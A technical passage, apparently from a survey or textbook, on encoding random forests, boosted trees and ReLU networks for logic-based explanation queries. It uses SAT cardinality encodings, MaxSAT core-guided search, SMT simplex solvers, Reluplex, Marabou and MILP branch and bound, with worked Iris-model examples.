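The clauses for a tree mention only that tree's tests and leaves, but comparing two classes' totals involves every tree in both classes. If each class has 50 trees with 8 leaves each, one class has 8⁵⁰ combinations of leaves, about 10⁴⁵, and almost every combination can have a different sum if the leaf values are arbitrary real numbers. Tests shared between trees rule out many of these combinations, but the solver has to work out which ones.

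Izza and Marques-Silva prove that voting alone makes a random forest hard to explain, even when each tree is trivial. They start from a formula that is an "or" of n terms, each an "and" of literals. For every term, they build a small tree that votes 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise. They then add n − 1 trees that always vote 1. The resulting forest of 2n − 1 trees predicts 1 exactly when at least one term is true. An abductive explanation of that prediction is a minimal set of literals that guarantees the formula is true. Recognising such a set is complete for Dᴾ, a class of problems that combine an NP question with a coNP question, so recognising an abductive explanation of a random forest is also Dᴾ-complete.

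### Counting equal votes

In a forest with majority voting, let vₜₖ mean that tree t votes for class k. If there are two classes and n trees, the rival r defeats the predicted class c when

Σₜ vₜᵣ ≥ ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 if a tie goes to c
Σₜ vₜᵣ ≥ ⌈n/2⌉ if a tie goes to r

These are cardinality constraints, linear inequalities over 0/1 variables in which every weight is 1. Choosing the right bound reproduces the program's rule for ties exactly. (Izza and colleagues print the second bound with ⌊n/2⌋, which would let one vote out of three win.)

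For three trees, "at least two of a, b and c" takes three clauses: a ∨ b, a ∨ c and b ∨ c. The same method works for any number of trees, because at least k of n variables are true exactly when every subset of n − k + 1 variables contains a true one. But the number of subsets grows quickly, and Karpiński and Piotrów (2017) recommend this direct encoding only for very small n and k. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, recall that every clause encoding of a majority is exponentially large unless it introduces auxiliary variables.

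A sorting network moves all the true inputs to the front, so its k-th output is true exactly when at least k inputs are. It is built from comparators, each of which takes two Boolean inputs a and b and outputs a ∨ b and a ∧ b, which puts a true value ahead of a false one. Each comparator needs six clauses. The odd-even network sorts two halves separately and then merges them, using on the order of n log² n comparators for n inputs. *Cardinality Networks* (Asín, Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and colleagues, 2011) reduces this to the order of n log² k by sorting only as far as the k-th output, but the saving is modest for a majority vote, where k is about half of n.

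Another option is to count in binary. The counter in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints* (Sinz, 2005) has n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 1 full adders, which add three bits, and at most ⌊log₂ n⌋ half adders, which add two. Each full adder takes 14 clauses and each half adder takes 7. For a forest of 100 trees in which the rival needs 51 votes, the three methods compare as follows.

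| Method | Building blocks | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| list of subsets | none | about 10²⁹ |
| odd-even sorting network, padded to 128 inputs | 1,471 comparators | at most 8,826 |
| binary counter | 93 full adders, at most 6 half adders | at most 1,344, plus a comparison with 51 |

The smallest formula isn't necessarily the fastest to solve. SAT solvers rely heavily on unit propagation. When all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the solver makes the last one true without guessing. Suppose at least three of four trees must vote for the rival and the first does not, so the other three must. Unit propagation sets all three votes at once in a sorting network but none of them in the binary counter, where the solver has to guess and backtrack.

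### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a class's own votes don't settle whether it wins. Ji and Darwiche give an example with ten trees in which four votes are enough if the other classes get three each, but not if they get five and one. The encoding has to compare two counts, and it can do so with a single cardinality constraint:

Σₜ vₜᵣ ≥ Σₜ vₜc ⟺ Σₜ vₜᵣ + Σₜ ¬vₜc ≥ n

The equivalence holds because the number of trees that do not vote for c is n minus the number that do. If ties go to c, the bound on the right becomes n + 1. A network for 100 trees now has 200 inputs, or 256 after padding, and 3,839 comparators.

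Izza and colleagues also describe sorting each class's votes separately and then comparing the two sorted lists. The comparison can simply require that whenever the i-th output for c is true, the i-th output for the rival is true too. This takes 100 two-literal clauses and two networks of 1,471 comparators each, so it avoids the last 897 comparators of the combined network.

One comparison per rival becomes expensive when there are many classes. The datasets that Izza and Marques-Silva used have up to 26, which would require 25 comparisons. They reduce these to two, one for rivals numbered below c and one for rivals numbered above it. Ties go to the lowest-numbered class in their forests, so the two groups need different bounds. For each group, the encoding works like this:

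1. Replace the rival's votes in the comparison with fresh variables z₁, …, zₙ.
2. Introduce a selector pₖ for each rival k in the group, with the constraint pₖ → (zₜ ↔ vₜₖ) for every tree t. If the solver turns on pₖ, the comparison is about class k.
3. Add a dummy rival that receives every vote, so that the solver can satisfy the comparison without using a real class.
4. Require exactly one selector per group to be true, and forbid the solver from choosing the dummy in both groups.

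The solver can therefore satisfy the formula only if at least one real rival wins. For 26 classes and 100 trees, the selectors add about 5,200 short clauses, fewer than one more sorting network would add.

Ji and Darwiche instead use sorting networks to build a circuit whose only inputs are features. The auxiliary variables in a SAT encoding cause no problem for a yes/no check, but they mean that the formula no longer describes a class in terms of the features alone. To avoid them, Ji and Darwiche pass the trees' formulas through the comparators as "or" and "and" operations. The resulting circuit has size on the order of S + nK log² n, where S is the combined size of the tree formulas and K is the number of classes. A second step turns the circuit into a form from which a program can list all explanations of a decision. They have no useful bound on the computation this step requires, and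 say the approach takes more computation than SAT queries that look for one explanation.

### Weighted votes

Boosted trees add up real-valued leaf weights. Random forests trained with scikit-learn also use weights, because each leaf stores a probability for every class and the forest averages them. Izza and colleagues handle these forests by making one copy of each tree per class, with that class's probabilities at the leaves. Both kinds of model then lead to the same condition for a rival r to defeat c:

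Σ wₗtₗ over the leaves of r's trees − Σ wₗtₗ over the leaves of c's trees ≥ 0

This is a pseudo-Boolean constraint with arbitrary weights. For virginica against setosa in the Iris model, it needs only five leaf variables because trees with the same tests share these variables.

| Variable | True when | Contribution to its species' total |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | petal length < 2.45 | setosa 0.72284 |
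| t₂ | petal length ≥ 2.45 | setosa −0.41527 |
| t₃ | petal length < 4.75 | virginica −0.41645 |
| t₄ | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width < 1.7 | virginica 0.16249 |
| t₅ | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width ≥ 1.7 | virginica 0.72452 |

Virginica draws level with setosa or beats it when

−0.41645t₃ + 0.16249t₄ + 0.72452t₅ − 0.72284t₁ + 0.41527t₂ ≥ 0

The usual translations into clauses require positive integer weights. The negative weights are easy to remove because exactly one leaf per tree is true. Adding the same amount to every leaf of a tree raises the total by that amount for every input, so the right-hand side can rise by the same amount. Adding 0.41645 to virginica's coefficients and 0.72284 to setosa's, and then multiplying by 100,000, gives

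57,894t₄ + 114,097t₅ + 113,811t₂ ≥ 113,929

The multiplication is exact here only because the table gives five decimals. XGBoost stores leaf values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are integers divided by powers of two. Scaling them exactly is possible but typically produces integers of 25 bits or more. Shorter weights make the formula smaller but can change the answer. For a flower with 3 cm petals, setosa leads virginica by −0.41527 to −0.41645. With two decimals, both totals become −0.42, and the tie counts as a counterexample.

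### Translating a weighted sum into clauses

A decision diagram considers one variable at a time and keeps track of how much weight is still missing. In the example, t₅ alone is enough to satisfy the inequality. If t₅ is false, t₂ and t₄ must both be true, because t₂ alone falls 118 short and t₄ alone is far too light. The diagram has three nodes, and the inequality reduces to the clauses t₅ ∨ t₄ and t₅ ∨ t₂. Branches can merge when their partial sums leave the same choices open, which keeps the diagram small, but few merge when the weights are large and irregular. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* reports a proof that some constraints have no diagram of polynomial size. Its remedy is to split each weight into powers of two, for example 6x into 4x + 2x, and encode each node of the resulting diagram in two clauses.

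Binary adders sum the weights bit by bit. Comparing two classes with 50 trees each requires adding 100 numbers. With 25-bit weights, this takes 99 additions of at most 33 columns each, or roughly 45,000 clauses. The encoding never grows exponentially, but it propagates as poorly with weighted votes as with equal ones.

A totalizer arranges the terms in a binary tree of partial sums, and each node has one variable for every value its sum can take. It works well when many sums are equal. *Learning to Select SAT Encodings for Pseudo-Boolean and Linear Integer Constraints* (Ulrich-Oltean, Nightingale and Walker, 2023) gives an example with seven terms, weighted 20, 30, 20, 40, 10, 20 and 1. A totalizer encodes it with 20 extra variables and 36 clauses, while the paper's own variant needs 10 extra variables and 30 clauses.

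They also encode constraints whose terms come in groups with at most one true member, which can make the formula much smaller. The leaves of a decision tree form such a group. Two trees with 8 leaves each have at most 64 combined sums, whereas 16 unrelated variables have up to 65,536. Even so, if all the sums differ, a node that joins two groups of four trees combines 4,096 values with another 4,096, which takes almost 17 million clauses. Rounding the weights limits the growth, since sums that round to the same integer share a variable.

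| Translation | Worst-case size for n terms with largest weight a | Does unit propagation find every forced value? |
|---|---|---|
| decision diagram | exponential in n | yes |
| decision diagram with weights split into powers of two | on the order of n³ log a | yes |
| binary adders | proportional to the total number of bits in the weights | no |
| totalizer | exponential in n | yes |

Ulrich-Oltean and colleagues also include two "watchdog" encodings of polynomial size. The smaller one detects when the constraint can no longer be satisfied, but it can miss forced values. The other finds all forced values, but is often too large to be practical.

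No encoding is best for every constraint. Eén and Sörensson (2006), in *Translating Pseudo-Boolean Constraints into SAT*, found that with a suitable mix of three encodings, a SAT solver performed about as well as the best solvers built for pseudo-Boolean constraints. *Encoding PB Constraints into SAT via Binary Adders and BDDs* (2018) notes that there was still no generally accepted choice. Ulrich-Oltean and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to choose among nine encodings, using 614 problem instances.

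### Turning the comparison into a MaxSAT objective

Ignatiev and colleagues keep the trees and feature domains as hard clauses but, instead of writing the inequality as clauses, use a MaxSAT solver to maximise the rival's total minus the predicted class's total. If the maximum is zero or more, the solver has found a counterexample. If it is negative for every rival, the prediction is guaranteed.

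A positive term such as 0.72452t₅ becomes the soft clause t₅ with weight 0.72452. A negative term needs one more step, because soft clauses have positive weights:

−w·t = w·(¬t) − w

The term −0.72284t₁ thus becomes the soft clause ¬t₁ with weight 0.72284, together with a constant of −0.72284. The comparison of virginica with setosa has five soft clauses:

| Soft clause | Weight |
|---|---|
| t₅ | 0.72452 |
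| ¬t₁ | 0.72284 |
| ¬t₃ | 0.41645 |
| t₂ | 0.41527 |
| t₄ | 0.16249 |

The constants add up to −1.13929, so virginica's lead over setosa equals the satisfied weight minus 1.13929. Flowers fall into four groups:

| Petal length | Petal width | Satisfied weight | Virginica's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2.45 | any | 0 | −1.13929 |
| 2.45 to below 4.75 | any | 1.13811 | −0.00118 |
| 4.75 or more | below 1.7 | 1.71705 | 0.57776 |
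| 4.75 or more | 1.7 or more | 2.27908 | 1.13979 |

With petal length fixed at 1.4, only the first row remains, and the maximum is negative, so virginica can't win. With only petal width fixed at 0.2, the maximum is 0.57776, and the solver returns a flower with long, narrow petals as a counterexample.

The MaxSAT solver takes the weights as real numbers, without scaling them to integers. In 2022, Ignatiev and colleagues knew of only two solvers that allowed this, LMHS and RC2. They chose RC2 because it uses core-guided search.

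### Core-guided search

A core-guided solver starts by assuming that every soft clause can hold, and lowers its expectations only when it has to. It works in a loop:

1. Ask a SAT solver to satisfy the hard clauses, the fixed feature values and all the soft clauses.
2. If this succeeds, the assignment is optimal, and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, the SAT solver returns a core, which is a set of soft clauses and fixed values that cannot all hold together with the hard clauses. At least one soft clause in the core must fail, so add the smallest weight in the core to the cost.
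4. Subtract that weight from each soft clause in the core, and add a new soft constraint that charges the same amount again if a second clause in the core fails. Return to step 1.

With no features fixed, t₄ and t₅ form a core, because petals can't be both narrower and wider than 1.7. The cost rises by 0.16249, the weight of t₄, which leaves t₅ with a weight of 0.56203. The new soft constraint is t₄ ∨ t₅. All the remaining soft constraints can be satisfied together, so the search ends after one core. Virginica's lead is always the sum of the positive coefficients in the objective, 1.30228, minus the cost. Here it is 1.13979, as shown in the last row of the table.

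The solver still does some addition, using variables that count failures. It introduces these variables only within the cores it finds, so it builds the parts of the sum needed for the search and never the full comparison.

### Reusing cores between checks

Computing an explanation takes many checks that differ only in which features are fixed. Ignatiev and colleagues create one MaxSAT solver per rival class at the start and pass it the fixed values as assumptions, which can change between calls. The underlying SAT solver keeps its learnt clauses from one call to the next.

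They also record the cores. The core {t₄, t₅} doesn't depend on any fixed value, so it is valid in every later check. If petal length is fixed at 1.4, t₅ and that value form a core, which remains valid as long as petal length stays fixed. A core can also depend on earlier cores through the constraints they added. A small separate SAT solver stores each dependency as a clause meaning "if all of these hold, this core is valid". Unit propagation then finds the usable cores in the right order without a full search, and each reused core saves a SAT call.

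The cores also show which fixed values a guarantee used, provided that the explainer collects them across all rivals.

### Stratification and early termination

Core-guided search slows down when the soft clauses all have different weights. Each core subtracts only its smallest weight from its clauses, so the heavier clauses keep uneven remainders and reappear in many later cores. Stratification reduces this by starting with the heaviest soft clauses and adding lighter ones level by level. Ignatiev and colleagues found that two standard rules for choosing the levels often failed on tree ensembles. One was too strict, and the other relies on repeated weights, but real leaf values rarely repeat.

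The paper's own rule, distance-based stratification, goes through the weights from highest to lowest. A weight joins the current level if it is closer to the mean of that level than to the mean of all the weights below it. Otherwise it starts a new level. In the Iris example, 0.72284 is 0.00168 away from 0.72452 and much further from the mean of the three lighter weights, 0.33140, so it joins the first level. The next weight, 0.41645, is 0.30723 away from the mean of the first level but 0.12757 from the mean of the two weights below it, so it starts a second level. This gives three levels: {t₅, ¬t₁}, {¬t₃, t₂} and {t₄}.

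The explainer needs only the sign of the optimum, so the solver can often stop early. The cost never falls during the search, and once it exceeds 1.30228, the sum of the positive coefficients, virginica's lead must be negative. Ignatiev and colleagues describe the limit as the rival's highest total, but that is only 0.72452 here, too low to guarantee a negative lead. With petal length fixed at 1.4, both clauses in the first level fail and the cost reaches 1.44736, so the solver can stop without processing the other three soft clauses. In the deletion run on the setosa flower, later checks that keep petal length fixed can reuse these two cores and settle the comparison with virginica without any SAT call.

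The solver can also stop early if it finds a counterexample. At the end of each level, it has an assignment that satisfies all the hard clauses and therefore describes a possible input. If the rival's lead on that input is already zero or more, the input is a counterexample, and the solver doesn't need to find a better one.

When there are several rivals, a guarantee fails if any one of them can win, so the order in which the explainer tries them matters. In 2026, Izza and colleagues added a rule that favours rivals involved in recent results, and they start each search from the previous assignment. They expect this to help most with contrastive explanations, where successive counterexamples tend to be close together and belong to the same class.

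## Linear real arithmetic in SMT solvers

The MaxSAT approach avoids writing the comparison of two classes as clauses, but it still needs every feature cut into intervals first. An SMT solver for linear real arithmetic works without intervals and takes the sums as they stand. Its basic statements are inequalities of the form

Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ ≤ b or Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ < b

where the xᵢ are real variables and the wᵢ and b are fixed numbers.

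### The loop between the SAT engine and simplex

An SMT solver's SAT engine treats each inequality as a Boolean variable and searches for an assignment that satisfies the logical structure of the formula. This search does not account for the arithmetic, so it may make both x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 true. A second procedure, based on the simplex method of linear programming, tests whether any real values satisfy all the inequalities in the assignment. If none do, it returns a set of those inequalities that cannot all be true, and the SAT engine adds a clause requiring at least one of them to be false. The loop ends when simplex finds suitable values or when no assignment satisfies the clauses.

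*A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (Dutertre and de Moura, 2006) introduced the standard version of the simplex procedure. *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* (King and Barrett, 2013) describes it as the core of nearly every leading SMT solver of the time, and Z3, one of the most widely used, still relies on a dual simplex method of this kind. Before the search starts, the solver gives every sum in the formula a name, such as s = x + y. Each inequality then becomes a bound on one variable, such as s ≤ 2. The equations that define the names stay the same throughout the search, and only the bounds change.

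The procedure keeps a value for every variable, and these values always satisfy the equations. When a variable violates a bound, the procedure searches that variable's equation for another variable that can move in the direction needed to fix the violation. It then pivots, rewriting the equations so that the two variables swap places, and sets the first variable to the bound it violated. If no other variable in the equation can move in the needed direction, the constraints have no solution.

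### A conflict worked by hand

The following formula extends a small example from Dutertre and de Moura:

x ≤ −4 ∧ x ≥ −8 ∧ y − x ≤ 1 ∧ (x + y ≥ −3 ∨ y ≥ −5)

The solver introduces the variables s₁ = y − x and s₂ = x + y and sets all variables to zero. The SAT engine must set the first three inequalities to true. Suppose it also sets x + y ≥ −3 to true to satisfy the disjunction.

| New bound | x | y | s₁ | s₂ |
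|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x ≤ −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| x ≥ −8 | −4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| s₁ ≤ 1 | −4 | −3 | 1 | −7 |
| s₂ ≥ −3 | conflict | | | |

The bound s₁ ≤ 1 requires a pivot. It lowers y to −3 and leaves the equation s₂ = 2x + s₁. To reach −3, s₂ would have to rise, but x and s₁ are both at their upper bounds. The conflict therefore consists of x ≤ −4, s₁ ≤ 1 and s₂ ≥ −3, and it is easy to confirm, since 2 × (−4) + 1 = −7. The bound x ≥ −8 plays no part, so the new clause leaves it out:

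¬(x ≤ −4) ∨ ¬(y − x ≤ 1) ∨ ¬(x + y ≥ −3)

The formula requires the first two inequalities, so unit propagation makes x + y ≥ −3 false and then y ≥ −5 true. The values x = −4 and y = −3 already satisfy the resulting constraints, so the solver returns them.

A conflict found this way is minimal, because removing any one of its bounds makes the rest satisfiable. Dutertre and de Moura call minimal conflicts critical. Two of their earlier solvers produced them and performed much better than a predecessor that did not. A shorter clause excludes more combinations, so the SAT engine has fewer left to try.

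### Strict inequalities

Simplex works with "≤" and "≥", but a tree ensemble trained by XGBoost uses strict tests such as "petal length < 4.75". Dutertre and de Moura turn this test into "petal length ≤ 4.75 − δ", where δ stands for a positive quantity smaller than any positive real number. The solver represents every value as a pair c + kδ and compares two pairs by their ordinary parts c, using k only to break ties. Once it has a solution, it replaces δ with a positive real number small enough to keep every inequality true.

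The Iris model's prediction for the virginica flower changes just below a petal length of 4.75. The solver can work with 4.75 − δ and return a concrete length slightly under the threshold, so the encoder doesn't have to choose a tolerance in advance.

### Logistic models

A logistic model computes a score z = w·x + b and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Linear arithmetic can't express the exponential, but the decision doesn't depend on it. The sigmoid always increases and σ(0) = 0.5, so the probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when the score is positive. A model with weights 10 and 10 and bias −9 predicts "positive" when 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 9 > 0, which is the slanted classifier again. To check whether x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.45 guarantee that prediction, the solver receives

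x₁ = 0.6 ∧ x₂ = 0.45 ∧ 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 9 ≤ 0

and finds a conflict immediately, because the score is 1.5. The worst-case grid with two bins per feature could not prove this. If the explainer frees x₂, the solver returns a counterexample such as x₂ = 0. Neither query contains an "or", so the SAT engine has nothing to decide.

Some applications use a different cut-off. A bank might approve a loan only if the predicted probability of repayment is at least 0.8, which means a score of at least ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386294. This number is irrational, so the encoder must round it. When checking an approval, it should round up and search for a score below 1.3863. The search then covers every counterexample, but also includes some inputs that score just above the true cut-off.

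With several classes, each class has its own linear score, and the condition that another class wins is a disjunction with one inequality per rival. An SMT solver accepts this disjunction directly. *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025) points out that a MILP solver doesn't, so one of its encodings for neural networks adds a 0/1 variable for each rival.

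### Tree ensembles

Izza and colleagues encode a boosted-tree model with one real variable rₜ for the contribution of each tree t, one implication for each path and one sum for each class. The two setosa trees of the Iris model become

- petal length < 2.45 → r₁ = 0.42762
- ¬(petal length < 2.45) → r₁ = −0.21853
- petal length < 2.45 → r₄ = 0.29522
- ¬(petal length < 2.45) → r₄ = −0.19674
- S(setosa) = r₁ + r₄

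Each virginica tree needs three implications, and S(virginica) = r₃ + r₆. Virginica wins if S(virginica) ≥ S(setosa). For a random forest with majority voting, each path implies a vote for a class, and each sum is the number of votes for a class.

Suppose the explainer fixes petal length at 1.4. This makes "petal length < 2.45" and "petal length < 4.75" true, and the implications then set r₁, r₄, r₃ and r₆. These values put virginica's score below setosa's, which contradicts the inequality, so the solver reaches a conflict without making any decisions.

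If the tests are inequalities over a real variable for petal length, the solver can infer that a value below 2.45 is also below 3. This kind of inference, which Dutertre and de Moura say takes very little computation, makes the ordering clauses of the SAT encoding unnecessary. Izza and colleagues instead represent the tests as Boolean variables, which still need the ordering clauses to rule out impossible combinations of test results.

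The formula grows in proportion to the number of leaves and the length of the paths. An ensemble with two classes and 50 eight-leaf trees per class needs 800 implications, 100 real variables, two sums and one comparison. Binary adders alone took roughly 45,000 clauses for an ensemble of this size.

### ReLU neurons

A ReLU neuron, y = max(0, z), has two cases:

(z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (z ≥ 0 ∧ y = z)

In the first case the neuron is inactive, and in the second it is active. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrated their 2018 encoding with a block of two neurons that has the weight matrix [2, −1; 1, 1] and biases [−1, 1]. Written for an SMT solver, the block is

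- z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1
- z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 1
- (z₁ ≤ 0 ∧ y₁ = 0) ∨ (z₁ ≥ 0 ∧ y₁ = z₁)
- (z₂ ≤ 0 ∧ y₂ = 0) ∨ (z₂ ≥ 0 ∧ y₂ = z₂)

To turn the block into a classifier, let y₁ and y₂ be the scores of classes 1 and 2, and let both features range from 0 to 3. The input (3, 1) has scores 4 and 5, so the prediction is class 2. To find out whether x₂ = 1 guarantees it, the solver adds y₁ ≥ y₂ and searches for a value of x₁. Three conflicts settle the question:

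- If neuron 2 is inactive, x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≤ 0, which is impossible because x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ = 1.
- If neuron 2 is active and neuron 1 is inactive, y₁ = 0 but y₂ = x₁ + 2 ≥ 2.
- If both are active, y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ − 2 = x₁ − 4, which is at most −1.

The guarantee holds. With x₁ = 3 fixed and x₂ free, the solver finds x₂ = 0, where class 1 has the higher score, 5 to 4, so {x₂} is the only abductive explanation.

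Two neurons have four combinations of cases, but the first conflict doesn't involve neuron 1, so it rules out two of them at once. In larger networks, conflicts seldom rule out enough combinations this way. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that the solver may have to check 2ⁿ cases for a network with n neurons. They had seen this happen in practice and considered the direct encoding usable only for very small networks.

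### Exact numbers and repeated queries

Most SMT solvers calculate with exact fractions, so sums of any length have no rounding error. The solvers can also load a trained model without changing it, because every finite floating-point number is a fraction. For example, the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is 13,421,773/134,217,728. The result is exact for a model that adds real numbers, but not necessarily for a deployed program that rounds after each addition. Katz and colleagues estimate that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating point, because the numerators and denominators can become very large.

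The design also suits the deletion procedure, which makes a series of nearly identical solver calls. Fixing a feature at vⱼ adds the bounds xⱼ ≤ vⱼ and xⱼ ≥ vⱼ, and freeing it restores the earlier ones. This needs no pivots or changes to the equations. Learnt clauses remain valid because each includes any fixed values its conflict depended on. After proving a guarantee, the solver reports a set of fixed values called an unsatisfiable core. This set may still contain unnecessary features because, although each simplex conflict is minimal, the proof may combine many of them.

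Dutertre and de Moura attributed part of their solver's success to backtracking that takes little computation. In their 2006 tests, which included integer problems, the solver failed on 62 of 1,343 problems, while the next best solver that accepted all of them failed on 229.

### Long sums

The simplex procedure uses only the inequalities that the SAT engine has asserted. It cannot use an "or" that the engine has not yet decided, which makes long sums difficult. With petal length fixed at 1.4, versicolor can't reach setosa's total, but the encoding above places no limit on r₂ until the solver has picked a leaf of tree 2. The solver therefore has to refute three cases separately: narrow sepals with narrow petals, narrow sepals with wide petals, and wide sepals.

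An encoder can help by adding the largest leaf value of each tree as a bound. With r₂ ≤ 0.36131 and r₅ ≤ 0.27994, the solver can reject versicolor without examining any cases. These bounds are much weaker in a large ensemble, where no single input reaches the best leaf of every tree. Suppose two classes have 50 trees each, and the leaf values in every tree range from −0.1 to 0.1. The rival's lead is then at most 100 × 0.1 = 10. Deciding one tree lowers this bound by at most 0.2, so the solver must decide at least 51 trees before the sum alone can produce a conflict. The resulting clause involves all 51 trees and rules out very few other combinations.

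A MILP solver reduces this problem with a relaxation, which loosely represents all the undecided choices at once and gives a bound on the whole sum. A standard SMT solver has no such relaxation. Dutertre and de Moura do derive bounds on a sum from bounds on its terms, but they note that the derived bounds can be weak or even infinite.

The simplex procedure also fixes one violated bound at a time and may break others in the process. King and Barrett observe that it has no overall measure of progress and can return to the same state repeatedly, so after a certain number of pivots solvers switch to a slower rule that guarantees termination. Their alternative tries to reduce the total amount by which all variables violate their bounds. It did noticeably better on some problems that need many pivots.

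### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for neural networks, handles each constraint y = max(0, z) within the simplex procedure instead of giving the SAT engine a disjunction for each neuron. The values of z and y may temporarily violate this constraint, just as a variable may temporarily violate a bound. Reluplex repairs a violation by changing either z or y. It splits the problem into the neuron's active and inactive cases only after repairing the same neuron five times, a limit the team chose by experiment.

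One published example has an input x between 0 and 1, two neurons with inputs z₁ = x and z₂ = −x and outputs y₁ and y₂, and a network output of y₁ + y₂. The query is whether the network output can be between 0.5 and 1.

| Step | x | z₁ | y₁ | z₂ | y₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| raise the output to 0.5, and y₁ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| raise z₁ to match y₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
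| raise x to match z₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| lower z₂ to −x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

All constraints now hold, and Reluplex has found a solution without splitting on either neuron.

Repairs of this kind help Reluplex find counterexamples. To guarantee that none exists, it relies more on bounds. If the bounds show that z is always positive or always negative, the neuron must be active or inactive, respectively, and Reluplex doesn't need to split on it. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. After splits on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

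Reluplex can still need many splits. It took 1,522,384 to prove one safety property for 41 of these networks, or about 37,000 per network. That is a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰ cases, but an abductive explanation needs one such proof for each feature it drops, unless a core removes several at once. Reluplex also uses floating-point arithmetic instead of exact fractions so that it can perform millions of pivots fast enough. It monitors the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

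### Marabou

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) describes a version that still delays splits but chooses its repairs differently. Its default procedure, DeepSoI, extends the idea of minimising total violation from bounds to neurons. It first replaces each undecided neuron with linear inequalities that allow somewhat more than the neuron does, including y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Given these two inequalities, the smaller of y and y − z is zero exactly when y = max(0, z), so it can measure how far the neuron is from correct behaviour. DeepSoI searches for values that bring the total of this measure over all neurons to zero. If the search gets stuck, Marabou splits on the neuron that appears to have the largest effect on the total.

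Marabou also represents a split as a change of bounds. For each neuron it can introduce a variable a = y − z with a ≥ 0. Adding a ≤ 0 makes the neuron active, and adding y ≤ 0 makes it inactive, so the equations stay fixed, as in Dutertre and de Moura's solver. Wu and colleagues report that this cut the running time of the simplex engine by more than half.

At every new state of the search, Marabou passes the current input ranges through the network layer by layer to tighten the bounds on each neuron. This gives it information about undecided neurons that a general SMT solver lacks. The 2024 version did not yet have the full clause learning of a SAT solver, although Wu and colleagues were working towards it. Newer tools still build on the original method, including *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verifier for convolutional networks.

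In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues computed explanations with general SMT solvers and a MILP solver. They knew of faster specialised programs such as Reluplex but did not test them, because their procedure had to add and remove constraints between checks. Researchers have since used Marabou to compute abductive explanations for networks that process images and text and networks that steer robots.

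## Mixed-integer programs for explanation queries

A solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs) can bound the sum of all neuron or tree outputs before it fixes whether any neuron is active or which leaf any tree reaches. It first lets every 0/1 variable take any value between 0 and 1 and computes the best objective value under all the linear constraints at once. How tight this bound is depends largely on the encoding.

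### Branch and bound

The relaxation of a MILP is the problem that remains when its 0/1 variables may take fractional values. It is an ordinary linear program, which solvers can handle quickly. Every solution of the original problem is also a solution of the relaxation, so the maximum of the relaxation is never below the true maximum. Branch and bound relies on this fact. To maximise an objective, the solver works as follows:

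1. Solve the relaxation of the current problem.
2. If it has no solution, or its maximum is no better than the best genuine solution so far, discard the problem. This is called pruning.
3. If every 0/1 variable came out as 0 or 1, record the solution as the best so far.
4. Otherwise, pick a variable with a fractional value, create one subproblem where it is 0 and one where it is 1, and apply the same steps to both.

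To check entailment, the solver only has to determine whether a rival's lead can reach zero. It can therefore discard any subproblem whose maximum is negative, and stop as soon as it finds a feasible solution with a lead of zero or more.

The two-neuron network from the SMT section has z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 1, features between 0 and 3, and class scores y₁ and y₂. The question was whether x₂ = 1 guarantees class 2. Neuron 2 is always active because z₂ is at least 1, so y₂ = x₁ + 2. Neuron 1 gets a 0/1 variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is active. Suppose the encoder has established only that z₁ lies between −10 and 10, and writes

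- y₁ ≥ z₁ and y₁ ≥ 0
- y₁ ≤ z₁ + 10(1 − a)
- y₁ ≤ 10a

The solver then maximises y₁ − y₂.

| Problem | Maximum lead of class 1 | Reached at | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 | 2 | x₁ = 3, a = 0.7 | branch on a |
| a = 1 | −1 | x₁ = 3 | record as best so far |
| a = 0 | −2 | x₁ = 0 | prune |

The classifier can't predict class 1, so the guarantee holds. In the first row, the relaxation lets neuron 1 output 7 when its true output is 4. The exact range of z₁ over all inputs is −4 to 5. If these bounds replace −10 and 10, the first maximum is −5/9 and the solver finishes without branching.

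### Two encodings of a ReLU neuron

Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, split the weighted sum z into a positive part y and a negative part s:

- z = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- a = 0 → y ≤ 0
- a = 1 → s ≤ 0
- a ∈ {0, 1}

The two indicator constraints force either y or s to zero, so that y = max(0, z). They are needed because adding the same amount to y and s leaves the equation true. Fischetti and Jo give the 0/1 variable the opposite meaning, with 1 for an inactive neuron. Ignatiev and colleagues chose this encoding for their 2018 explanations because it doesn't require working out good constants.

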